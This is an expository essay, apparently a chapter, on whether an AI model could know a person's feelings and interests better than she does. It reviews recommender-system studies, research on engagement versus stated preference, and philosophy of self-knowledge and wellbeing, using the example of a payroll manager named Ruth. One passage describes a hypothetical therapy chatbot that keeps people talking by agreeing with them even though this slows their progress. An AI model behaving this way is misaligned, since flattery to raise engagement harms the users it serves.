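### Software's forecast against the person's own

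The obvious test would be to have a model and a person each forecast the person's feelings, then use experience sampling to see which forecast was closer. Such tests are hard to find and may not have been published. The most similar study is *You Know What You Will Like*, in which people predicted their own film ratings better than recommender systems did. Members of MovieLens predicted how they would rate films they hadn't seen, and in 551 cases they later rated the film.

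| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error (stars) | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| All the software's information combined | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The members' average rating was within 0.02 stars of their average forecast. Their advantage over the software was less certain in predicting which of two films they would prefer. The gap between the members' 72% and the software's 66% could be due to chance, so software may be about as good as a person at this task. The software also did as well as the members, or slightly better, on 238 mostly old and popular films that members had rated long before and then reported as unseen. It did worst, relative to the members, on films that few people had rated.

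Adding the members' forecasts to all the software's information cut its squared error by 26%, but adding the software's information to the members' forecasts brought no clear improvement. The members evidently knew something about themselves or the film that was missing from the ratings of hundreds of thousands of people. Their earlier forecasts about other films couldn't replace a forecast about this one, so they would have had to make a new forecast for each film.

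But members rated films after watching them, sometimes months after making the forecast, so a rating is closer to a remembered feeling than to a feeling during the film. People's forecasts, at least of unpleasant feelings, match what they remember better than what they felt at the time. The same members might have predicted less accurately if someone had asked them how they felt halfway through the film. The test also covered only conventional recommender systems, and only the 2% of forecasts that members followed with a rating.

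The results on how well people and AI predict momentary feelings come from separate studies. *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context* reports an attempt to predict people's moods by applying machine learning to phone data, repeated surveys and information about their social networks. On average, the models explained 6% of the variation in mood. They explained up to 30% for the most predictable participants, but did worse than a simple baseline for others.

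Moeck and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how well people do themselves. For a given person, a forecast one point higher than usual went with pleasant feelings 0.26 points higher the next day. Multiplying this by the spread of the person's forecasts (11.87) and dividing by the spread of their momentary ratings (13.26) gives a correlation:

0.26 × 11.87 ÷ 13.26 ≈ 0.23

People's forecasts from the night before explained roughly 5% of the variation in how pleasant they felt from one moment to the next. The two studies differ too much in their participants, scales and methods to show whether a person or a model would predict better. Much of how someone feels in the afternoon depends on things that neither they nor a model could have known the night before, such as a rude email or a cancelled meeting.

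## Does predicting a choice reveal what is good for the person?

Choices are easier to study than feelings because they leave records. Software can log whether Ruth stays at the building firm, which film she starts and how long she scrolls on her phone at night, and learn to predict all three. If people always chose what was best for them, a model that predicted their choices would also identify what was best for them. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference, and most recommender systems treat what users do as evidence of what they want.

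*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) shows how this can go wrong with an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It keeps milk in stock and sometimes orders a food the owner has never heard of but turns out to like. The owner also finishes any bag of Doritos within reach, and has limited this until now by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects that the bags keep getting emptied, so it orders large ones, and then more of them. It accurately predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. The manufacturer isn't exploiting anybody, since it makes money only if owners like the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it.

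The inversion problem is the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare it to sonar. A submarine commander measures how long a sound takes to return in order to work out how far away another submarine is. Converting that time into a distance requires the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Without the physics, more echoes wouldn't help. Similarly, more data about meals would help the pantry predict meals, but inferring whether the owner was glad to have eaten them would also require a theory of how wants turn into behaviour. Psychologists can often say in which direction a bias pushes people, but much less often by how much.

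### When people watch more and benefit less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of the same problem for someone looking through a feed of posts or videos. They treat the user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective self that looks ahead. The model has four quantities:

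- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the cost of the time each item takes, which we can set at 1.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability, after each item, that impulse carries the user on to the next one.

While the interest lasts, the user wants to continue anyway, so impulse makes no difference. Let L be the expected number of items the user sees in this phase. The user sees one item and then, with probability q, is in the same position as before, so L = 1 + qL, which gives L = 1/(1 − q).

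After that, only impulse keeps the user watching. Call the expected number of these extra items M. With probability p the user sees one more and is again back where they started, so M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). The extra items are worth nothing to the reflective self but still take time. Therefore:

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = v/(1 − q) − expected length

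Suppose that v is 1.5 and q is 0.8.

| Probability of impulse (p) | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | +1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 8, if the user opens the app at all | −0.5 |

In this example, as p rises from 0 to 0.7, the user watches almost 50% more and loses nearly all the benefit. The benefit reaches zero at a p of about 0.71, where sessions are longest, averaging 7.5 items. Beyond that point, a user who looks ahead will not open the app. A company that kept making its feed harder to put down would therefore see sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly quit.

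The company could not detect this problem from session length alone. A user with no impulsive self whose interest lasts longer (a q of about 0.86) could also average 7.3 items per session. That user's net benefit would be about 3.7, roughly twenty times that of the user with an impulsive self.

Impulse isn't always bad for the user either, because content that is hard to resist may also be better. If v were 1.5 + 0.8p, the net benefit would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 as p went from 0 to 0.5, then start to fall. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host who keeps refilling the bowls, which is unkind if they hold potato chips and the guests are trying to stop, but harmless if they hold salad.

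In this model, quitting an app is a more informative choice than watching another video, because the reflective self makes it. If Ruth deletes an app she has used for two hours a day, the deletion gives an AI better evidence of what the app was worth to her than her hours of use did.

### Opposite wants, same behaviour

More data about behaviour cannot solve the inversion problem by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this by treating behaviour as the product of two unknowns. One is what the agent wants. The other is its planner, meaning everything that turns wants into actions, including every bias and bad habit. An observer sees only the actions. Here are two explanations of why Ruth has never sent her resignation letters:

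- Ruth wants to stay, and she always does what will get her what she wants.
- Ruth wants to leave, and she always does what will get her the opposite of what she wants.

Both explanations fit everything she has done. If they also cover all her other behaviour, they agree about everything she will ever do. A planner P turns wants R into behaviour P(R). A reversed planner, −P, treats wants as their opposites, so (−P)(R) = P(−R). It therefore turns the opposite wants, −R, into the same behaviour, (−P)(−R) = P(R), because the two reversals cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer wouldn't help to tell the explanations apart.

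The second explanation of Ruth's behaviour is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that scientists can't rule it out in the usual way, by preferring the simplest explanation that fits (Occam's razor). The reversed version only adds two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, for example that Ruth wants to do whatever she does. In a realistic account, she wants security and some sense of purpose but misjudges particular risks by particular amounts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that any such account is more complicated than the useless ones because it has to describe each of her biases.

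Every day, people nevertheless work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could learn these from observation alone.

Software that infers preferences from choices often assumes that people do what is best for them, apart from random slips. This works badly for someone who overeats Doritos every evening. The overeating isn't random, so the software will infer that they want to overeat. Some researchers have instead assumed a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimated its strength together with the person's preferences. That can work if they have picked the right bias.

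Information about how someone reached a decision can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing, and the call alone doesn't show which. If she called because she worked out that her strong cards gave her good odds, she wants the money. If she called because Bob looked sure of winning, she wants to lose. Ruth's messages contain at least some of her reasoning, unlike a log of her clicks.

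A language model would be unlikely to favour the absurd explanation of Ruth's behaviour, because it has learned from human writing how people usually explain each other's behaviour. So the proof doesn't show that the model would misinterpret her, but it does mean that even a perfect record of predicting her behaviour couldn't show that the model had interpreted her correctly. Her messages are behaviour too, so treating them as sincere and well informed is another assumption.

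Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest ways to get better evidence of what people want. Software could compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. If people constantly click on something but rarely finish it, the clicks are probably a poor guide to what they want. A company could also ask a small sample of users what they were glad to have seen and apply the answers to similar users. In the case of food, the answers might show that fifty-year-olds regret eating a lot of Doritos and eighteen-year-old athletes mostly don't. Even incomplete answers would help, since a pantry that restocks itself could order vegetables freely even if it were unclear whether to order more Doritos.

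### What people click on and what they say they want

Much of the evidence that people's choices differ from their considered wishes comes from social media. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's software would have shown, which it selected by predicting what the user would reply to, share or linger over. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed users both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

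Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranked feed made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. Milli and colleagues found that users liked the tweets in the ranked feed only slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for politics.

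Some kinds of choice match people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's software promoted from among those same posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study it disappeared for Republicans.

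Epstein and colleagues think replies may be the cause. The posts people liked or shared mostly fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, presumably because people often reply to disagree. X's software has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If Ruth keeps arguing with people who want to abolish overtime pay, software like this will show her more posts from such people. This explanation is tentative because the data on individual users' likes, shares and replies came from only 149 people.

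*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that tested whether people would limit their own screen time and how much money they would give up to do so. Its results are harder to dismiss than survey answers, since people might say they want a calmer feed because it sounds better. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could set daily limits that, in most cases, they couldn't immediately override. Of these, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them for the rest of the three-month experiment, without being paid to. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, and participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

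Another group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after the payments stopped they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who were never offered payment. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, since using the apps less for a while made people want them less afterwards. They combined the results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or about 48 minutes a day, meaning use beyond what people would have chosen for themselves in advance. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions and comes from volunteers who answered an advertisement at the start of the pandemic.

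Participants varied widely around that average. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A model would therefore be wrong about many people whether it assumed that everyone regretted their screen time or that everyone wanted every minute of it.

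A person who uses something too much may still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at roughly $20 billion a year across the United States. But they cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users benefits worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. Cutting down helped people concentrate but had no clear effect on their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, at least over a few weeks. People wanted to use their phones less, but a model that predicted large gains in happiness from doing so would probably have been wrong.

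The timing of a choice seems to affect how well it shows what a person wants. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would want a feature such as autoplay if they were choosing in advance. If they would, the feature may just be enjoyable; if they would rather restrict it but use it anyway, it is probably addictive. In their experiment, some people who reached a time limit had to wait two, five or twenty minutes before they could extend it. People feel less tempted when deciding whether to watch videos in twenty minutes than when deciding whether to watch the next one now, so the decision made in advance should be closer to what they want on reflection.

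### Teaching the software

Users can also try to show software what they want by refusing what they don't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculated how far ahead users have to think for this to be worthwhile. Suppose Ruth wants calm music while she works, but she also loves a singer whose songs distract her. The software tends to play the singer's songs because they keep people listening longer. A calm track is worth 10 to Ruth and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. To get calm tracks, she has to turn down songs she would have enjoyed.

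If most other users are happy with the singer, so that occasional refusals won't change the software's mind about what to play, refusing is worthwhile only if Ruth looks far enough ahead. In Shirali's model, the number of future recommendations she takes into account must be more than:

10 ÷ (10 − 8) = 5

If the singer's songs were worth 9 to Ruth, the number would be 10. The closer the two options are in value, the more patient she has to be. If she is less patient than that, she will play whatever comes up, and the software will treat her like someone who likes the singer best.

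A small button that lets users register their dislike can help, even if clicking it is a slight nuisance. Suppose a click costs Ruth 1, and calm tracks hold her attention for half as long as the singer's songs. The threshold then falls from 5 to:

(10 − (8 × ½ − 1)) ÷ (10 − 8) = 3.5

The click tells the software what she wants, so she doesn't have to refuse the songs every time.

Shirali's result is mathematical and includes no data on real users, but it suggests that choices depend on patience as well as taste. It also shows that choices can mislead in the other direction, because a patient Ruth turns down songs she likes. The same problem could arise with chatbots. In one of Shirali's examples, a therapy chatbot keeps people talking by agreeing with them, though this delays their progress. A company that judged the chatbot by conversation length would think the chatbot was doing well.

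### The case for trusting choices

Most of this work treats the reflective self as the real one. Kleinberg and colleagues say they side with it, counting its wishes as the person's "actual" preferences and the impulses as obstacles. They could use the same mathematics without making that choice. If Ruth laughs at silly videos until midnight and says the next morning that she should have read a book, she may have wasted her evening, or she may have had a good time and be repeating what she thinks sensible people say.

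Quick reactions can be better informed than slow ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that automatic responses sometimes beat deliberate ones in situations where people have had plenty of practice. After eleven years, Ruth can probably sense that a timesheet is wrong before she can say why. If she feels equally uneasy about the charity's accounts, a model shouldn't discount the feeling just because she can't defend it.

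What people say they want also changes too easily to be an obvious standard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people judged their own values. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements partly for this reason, and partly because people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, whereas a choice usually requires them to give something up. Choices can also reflect things a person has never put into words, as when Ruth twice turned down a promotion that would have taken her away from payroll.

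Following people's stated wishes can also have drawbacks, because reflection may correct some biases but express others. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But this was almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side remained. The new feed drew on only about twenty tweets per user, so a larger pool might give a different result. By contrast, an audit of Facebook that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe found that the software pushed down posts by friends of other races or religions, although users said they valued those posts equally.

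It can also be unclear which choice was the reflective one. Ruth may have written each resignation letter in a temper on a Sunday night and thought better of it on Monday, in which case keeping her job was the considered decision. Or she may have written each one after weeks of thought and then lost her nerve. A model can predict that she won't send the next letter without distinguishing between these explanations. To infer what she wants, it could use evidence such as when she wrote the letters, how often she redrafted them and what she told her sister that week. Even if she had stayed after careful thought, she might have been considering a charity quite unlike the one that has offered her the job.

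## Does first-person authority extend to one's interests?

A model that was unsure what Ruth wanted could ask her. If she said "I want to leave", most people would take her word for it more readily than her sister's. Philosophers call this first-person authority. In his essay *First Person Authority* (1984), Donald Davidson describes it as a presumption that people are right when they say what they currently believe, want or intend. The presumption doesn't apply to what they say about anybody else's mind. If it also covered "leaving would be good for me", a model that disagreed with Ruth about her interests would have to overcome it, however many of her messages the model had read.

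### Pain, belief and intention

First-person authority seems strongest for sensations. If Ruth says that her back hurts, it is hard to see how she could be wrong, or what a doctor could find that would prove her wrong. People can more easily be wrong about their attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes she doesn't because her therapist mistakenly tells her so. Davidson, who leaves pain aside, thinks such errors are possible because a belief or desire shows itself in many ways over time, so other people's evidence can sometimes outweigh what the person says. He thinks the person's word about their own attitudes keeps a special weight even then.

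With many claims, a person has authority about only part of what they say. One of Davidson's examples is someone who says they have noticed that a house is on fire. They have special authority about whether they believe there is a fire, but not about whether there is one. A person can also speak for some parts of an intention more directly than others. Whether a man means to lock a door by turning the key depends on what he wants and believes, which he can speak for directly, but also on whether those attitudes led in the right way to his turning the key.

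### Where the authority could come from

The traditional explanation is that people have inner access to their own minds. On one version, a person is directly aware of a pain, whereas they have to infer from a wet pavement that it rained last night. On another, the mind has something like a scanner that detects its own states. David Armstrong, who held this view, accepted that one person's scanner could in principle be linked to somebody else's mind. Ruth's advantage over a model would then depend on her having a scanner connected to her mind when the model does not.

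Davidson thinks that appealing to introspection only raises the question of why people should see their own minds better than other people's. He starts instead from speech. Suppose Ruth tells an AI model, "The charity is sound". She and the model both know that she holds this sentence true and knows what she means by it. It follows that Ruth knows what she believes, but not that the model does, because it still has to work out whether "sound" means solvent, honest or well run. A listener relies on clues, such as the speaker's background and other remarks, and can always misread them.

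Ruth can't interpret her own words in that way. She may sometimes misuse a word, but if she used words with no consistent connection to anything, nobody could find meaning in what she said. Anyone trying to understand her therefore has to presume that she usually knows what she means, and so knows what she thinks.

Other philosophers compare "I'm in pain" to a wince, which nobody expects to be backed by evidence. They call such statements avowals, and hold that an avowal expresses a state of mind directly instead of reporting something the speaker has found out about it. In the most radical version of this view, avowals are neither true nor false, so they don't amount to knowledge. In Dorit Bar-On's more moderate version, an avowal can be true and express knowledge. Listeners presume it is true because it comes straight from the feeling, without the speaker first having to judge what the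 feeling is.

Richard Moran (2001), in *Authority and Estrangement*, explains first-person authority by what people do when they make up their minds. He builds on Gareth Evans's remark that someone asked whether they think there will be a third world war answers by thinking about world politics, not by examining themselves. For Moran, people are entitled to answer questions about their beliefs this way because they form those beliefs for reasons and are responsible for them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) quotes his claim that such knowledge is "not based on evidence or observation" of oneself. If a friend asks Ruth whether she intends to take the job, she can come to know by deciding, whereas a model would have to look for signs of her intention in her emails.

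One objection is that thinking about a question may create a new belief without revealing what the person believed before. This is a bigger problem if Ruth wants to know what she has wanted for the past eleven years than if she wants to know what she intends now. Brie Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018) defends the rival view that people know their attitudes on empirical grounds, and denies that this would make them mere observers of their own minds.

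### Evidence that people misread themselves

Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they do things. The classic paper is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its studies, people chose from a row of products and explained their choice by the product's quality. The products were identical, and their position in the row had apparently influenced the choice.

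Results like this show that a group's explanations are wrong on the whole, but they usually don't show that any particular person's explanation is wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect errors in individuals. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the reasons, but for three of the pairs he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

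People noticed the switch straight away in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The detection rate was no more than 26% even when it included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Having unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Participants who missed the switch then explained a choice they hadn't made, with as much confidence, detail and emotion as when they explained their real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, so a person who had chosen a blonde woman might say they had picked her for her dark hair.

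Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too embarrassed to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions. It reports that in earlier experiments many people missed such switches even when researchers allowed for attention, engagement and social pressure. But some participants in the face experiment praised a smile that belonged to the face they had really chosen, so they evidently remembered something of their reasons. People also have little need to remember which stranger they found prettier, whereas Ruth has thought about her job for years.

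If Ruth says she turned down a promotion because she loves payroll, a model should therefore treat that as a theory about her past, which may be wrong. But Wilson later accepted that the 1977 studies concerned unconscious causes, and wrote that people have privileged access to the causes of their response when their conscious thinking produces it. The studies also didn't test whether people know what they currently feel or want, so they don't cast the same doubt on Ruth's statement that she doesn't want the promotion now.

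Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people are bad at judging their own current experience. His wife sometimes remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He sincerely checks and finds no anger, but by his own account he is usually wrong, because she can tell more from his face than he can by introspection. He thinks people make equally basic mistakes about what they see. Most believe that they see a large part of their desk in sharp detail at once, but the eye picks up fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. People probably miss this because they look straight at whatever they are checking. Schwitzgebel grants that some judgments are too obvious to get wrong, such as that one is seeing red while looking at a bright red object in good light, but he is much less sure that people know whether they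 enjoy Christmas.

Moods may be especially easy to miss. In *Do we know how happy we are?*, the philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that people could be seriously and widely mistaken about their own feelings, partly because a mood can affect their whole experience in ways they can't detect. Ruth might have been slightly tense at work for years and realise it only on holiday. Haybron argues that such errors are a real possibility, but he doesn't show how common they are.

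Peter Carruthers's theory would explain why people make these mistakes. He holds that people understand their own minds with the same system they use to understand others, which is what it evolved for. The system interprets what they can sense, including the words that run through their heads, in light of their situation. The philosopher Krista Lawlor, who holds a similar view, describes a woman called Katherine who finds herself thinking "have another" as she stands by her son's crib. Katherine still has to work out whether this is a real longing or an idle daydream, perhaps by imagining a newborn in her arms and noticing how she feels.

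If Carruthers is right, Ruth finds out whether she wants to leave in much the way a model would. She has evidence the model lacks, such as the words "just go" in her head on a Sunday night. But the model may remember more of what she has written and interpret it better. His account of self-knowledge is the most favourable to the idea that a model could know her attitudes better than she does.

Defenders of first-person authority have replies to both the theory and the evidence. Sydney Shoemaker argued that if people knew their own minds only by the methods they use on others, a perfectly rational person could be blind to their own mental states. Such a person might see themselves take an aspirin without realizing they were in pain. Shoemaker thought this was impossible, but his critics doubt that ordinary people are rational in the demanding sense his argument requires.

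The other reply is that nobody can check people's reports of their feelings without relying on such reports. A brain scan can reveal pain only because researchers first matched scans with what people said they felt. Schwitzgebel's example has the same difficulty, since somebody has to decide that his wife is right about the anger. He and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt analysed a set of experience-sampling reports together and still disagreed about how far to trust them. *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* argues that people are probably reliable judges of their own happiness in general, but points out that anyone who says so must already have some other measure of how happy people are. The same must be true of anyone who calls them unreliable. A model could correct Ruth on a particular evening because she spoke in a tone that usually goes with anger. It would have learned that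 connection largely from people who said they were angry, so it could not easily show that people in general are wrong about their anger.

### Trivial and substantial self-knowledge

The evidence looks less contradictory if we separate kinds of self-knowledge. In *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, Tooming and Miyazono (2023) use Quassim Cassam's distinction between trivial and substantial self-knowledge. Trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe it is raining, is easy to get and usually matters little. Substantial self-knowledge takes effort and evidence and bears on how you see yourself. Other people can challenge it, and may be better placed to know. Cassam's examples include knowing that you are generous, that you are a good administrator, that you are in love, and that a change of career would make you happy, which is almost exactly Ruth's question.

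First-person authority is a matter of degree. Ruth is unlikely to be wrong about wanting a cup of tea. She could more easily be wrong about wanting to leave her job, since she might, like Katherine, mistake a passing mood for a real wish. She could be wrong more easily still about whether leaving would be good for her.

Tooming and Miyazono think that the most substantial cases are hard because they depend on how a person would feel about things that haven't happened yet, which people often predict badly. In their extension of Katherine's story, she concludes that she values having another child, has one, and is disappointed. They take her disappointment as a sign that she valued it only superficially or not at all, because valuing something involves being disposed to have the right feelings about it. This inference seems hasty, since people are sometimes disappointed by things they value,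 and parents of newborns are often exhausted. But if Ruth's later feelings are even part of the evidence for what she values, neither she nor the model has that evidence yet, though the model may have more reports from people who made a similar move.

### "This job would be good for me"

Like a claim to have noticed a fire, Ruth's claim about the charity expresses a belief. She has authority about what she believes, but whether the belief is true depends on the charity's finances, its nine employees and how she will feel in two years. None of the explanations of first-person authority gives her special authority on those matters.

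Introspection gives her access, at most, to what is in her mind now. She can notice that her spirits lift when she thinks about the charity, and perhaps nobody else could notice this as directly. But she can't learn by introspection how long the payroll takes or whether the feeling will last.

Davidson's argument applies to the words she uses. She knows what she means by "good for me", so there is a presumption that she knows what she believes about the job. The model may have misunderstood her, for instance by assuming she was talking about money. But once it has understood her, the argument gives her belief no more weight than a well-informed stranger's.

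If Ruth's statement "this job would be good for me" is an avowal, it presumably expresses enthusiasm or hope. It would be inappropriate for a friend to tell her she isn't excited, but the friend could reasonably say she'd be bored by March, because being excited about a job doesn't make it suit her.

Moran's account counts even more clearly against Ruth's having special authority about her interests. On this account, Ruth should answer "do you believe the job would be good for you?" by thinking about the job. That is a good way to find out what she believes, but other people may know the relevant facts about the job better than she does. She could defer to the charity's treasurer about its reserves and still be the person who makes up her own mind.

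Such authority might extend to the future in one way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher McGeer points out that people can make claims about themselves come true. Someone who says "I want to go to the beach" commits to acting accordingly. If Ruth tells everyone that she will be happy at the charity, she may try harder to get on with the director and think less about her old salary. A forecast that ignored this effort would be incomplete, but her resolve can't change the work itself, which won't include four hundred timesheets to balance.

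### Do a person's aims make things good for them?

Someone might also defend Ruth's authority by arguing that her aims make things good for her, as members' votes make a club's rules, so her good is not a fact she has to discover. *Respect for autonomy* (Kious, *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2016) calls this the agent-constitution of the good, the view that autonomous people both know what is best for them and determine it through their desires and goals. Suppose a competent woman with diabetes decides not to take insulin. On this view, forcing it on her would be wrong, and taking it would not be in her interest either.

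Kious, a psychiatrist, thinks the view is appealing but false. He argues that autonomous people can be mistaken about their good even when it seems to depend only on their aims. He suggests that the view looks true because paternalism is usually at issue in private decisions, where we tend to overlook what besides people's aims limits their good. Other considerations would be obvious if the woman's decision affected her children, but we can easily suppose there are none when it affects only her.

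The view combines two claims, that Ruth's aims determine her good and that she knows what her good is. The second could be false even if the first were true. Groll lists several mistakes that any plausible view has to allow for. People can be wrong about what will make their lives go as they want, as Ruth would be if she moved to the charity for security and it then closed. They can also be wrong about what counts as living by their values on a particular occasion. Ruth might think loyalty requires her to stay with the building firm when the person she owes most to has already left. More controversially, misinformation can distort someone's whole idea of how to live.

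Ruth's aims may still contribute to her good without determining it. Groll finds it plausible that living by one's own deeply held values is part of a good life, even when those values are somewhat misguided. If Ruth moves because she believes in the charity's work, that counts in favour of the move in a way it wouldn't if her father had talked her into it. A model that left this out would underestimate how good the job could be for her, though a miserable enough job could outweigh it.

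How far an outsider can judge the rest depends on what the two sides disagree about. Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, imagines Mr Johnson giving different reasons for keeping his gangrenous toe:

- He thinks he will recover without the amputation. He and Dr Garcia want the same thing and disagree about the means, so she can answer him with medical evidence.
- He thinks God will cure him. If he means that God generally cures such cases, doctors can check how patients without an amputation fare. If he means only that God will cure him, no evidence available in time could settle the matter.
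- He would rather die with ten toes than live with nine. He accepts all the medical facts and disagrees about what matters, which no clinical trial could decide.

The medical ethicist Robert Veatch concluded from disagreements of this last kind that doctors seldom know what is best for their patients. Medical training doesn't teach anyone how much pain a longer life is worth. Groll replies that Veatch confuses lacking expertise with lacking knowledge, as Dr Garcia's common-sense judgment about the toe shows. By the same reasoning, a model could be right that someone is making a terrible choice without being an expert on what matters in life.

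That helps less with Ruth, because sensible people would disagree about whether she should take the job. Disagreements about ends can also be mistaken for disagreements about means. Groll mentions patients who want a surgeon to remove a healthy leg because they feel it doesn't belong to them. Patient and surgeon may both say they want the patient to be healthy but mean different things by it. Similarly, Ruth could agree with the model's assessment that she needs security, but have in mind colleagues she can rely on when the assessment refers to her pension.

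### What Ruth can settle by deciding

Ruth keeps her authority over what she now wants and what she is committed to, and it is strongest where she can make something true by making up her mind. A model may have predicted correctly for years that she would stay. On learning this, she can treat the three unsent letters as useful evidence about herself and still decide to go. She then intends to leave, and a forecast that she will stay is only a forecast that she won't carry out her intention. *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency* attributes to Moran the view that someone who could no longer speak for their own mind in this way would have an ethically damaging defect. Ruth would have this defect if she had to consult the model's forecast to learn what she intended, however accurate the forecast was.

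Groll makes a related point about patients. If a patient refused to have his toe amputated and his doctor replied that she would include his refusal in her assessment of what was good for him, he would be baffled. He was making a decision, and she treated it as evidence about his interests. His refusal doesn't show that keeping the toe is good for him.

Ruth also has less authority about her past than about her present. The emails may be more reliable than her memory about what she wanted six years ago. Even her present commitments have to show in what she does. If she says on Friday that she has decided to leave, but by the summer has neither handed in her notice nor felt that she had let herself down, the model would have some reason to doubt that she ever made up her mind.

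## How does the answer depend on what wellbeing is?

Ruth can settle what she intends to do, but whether the charity job would be good for her depends partly on what wellbeing is. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what is good for someone in itself, unlike wealth, which is good only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* reports that philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. On some desire theories, a person's good is what a perfectly informed adviser would want for them, so a well-informed outsider might seem to be an authority on it.

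### Feeling good

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, describes the theory broadly as the view that a person's life is going well if and only if they experience it, or its main ingredients, as agreeable or satisfying. On this view, the better job for Ruth is the one that would give her the better balance of good feelings over bad for the rest of her life. The charity's work would count only through its effects on how she feels.

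Ruth has the best evidence of how she feels at the moment, though she may overlook a slight, constant tension. But her decision depends on a total she can't observe, because it covers years of feelings in two jobs, one of which she hasn't tried. She has to remember past feelings and predict future ones, and people often do both badly, as Kahneman's cold-water trials and Moeck and colleagues' surveys showed.

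To do better, a model would need information about how Ruth felt at work at the time, how other payroll managers felt after similar moves, and how she differs from them, but it wouldn't need to feel what she feels. It would also need a way to weigh an hour of boredom against a minute of triumph, and Ruth has no obvious formula for that either.

### Getting what one wants

On the simplest desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they actually want. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, notes that on traditional versions, getting what they want benefits the person even if they never find out. If Ruth trained some clerks and wants them to do well after she leaves, their success is good for her even if she never hears about it. An outsider could therefore know that Ruth's life had gone better in this respect without Ruth knowing it herself.

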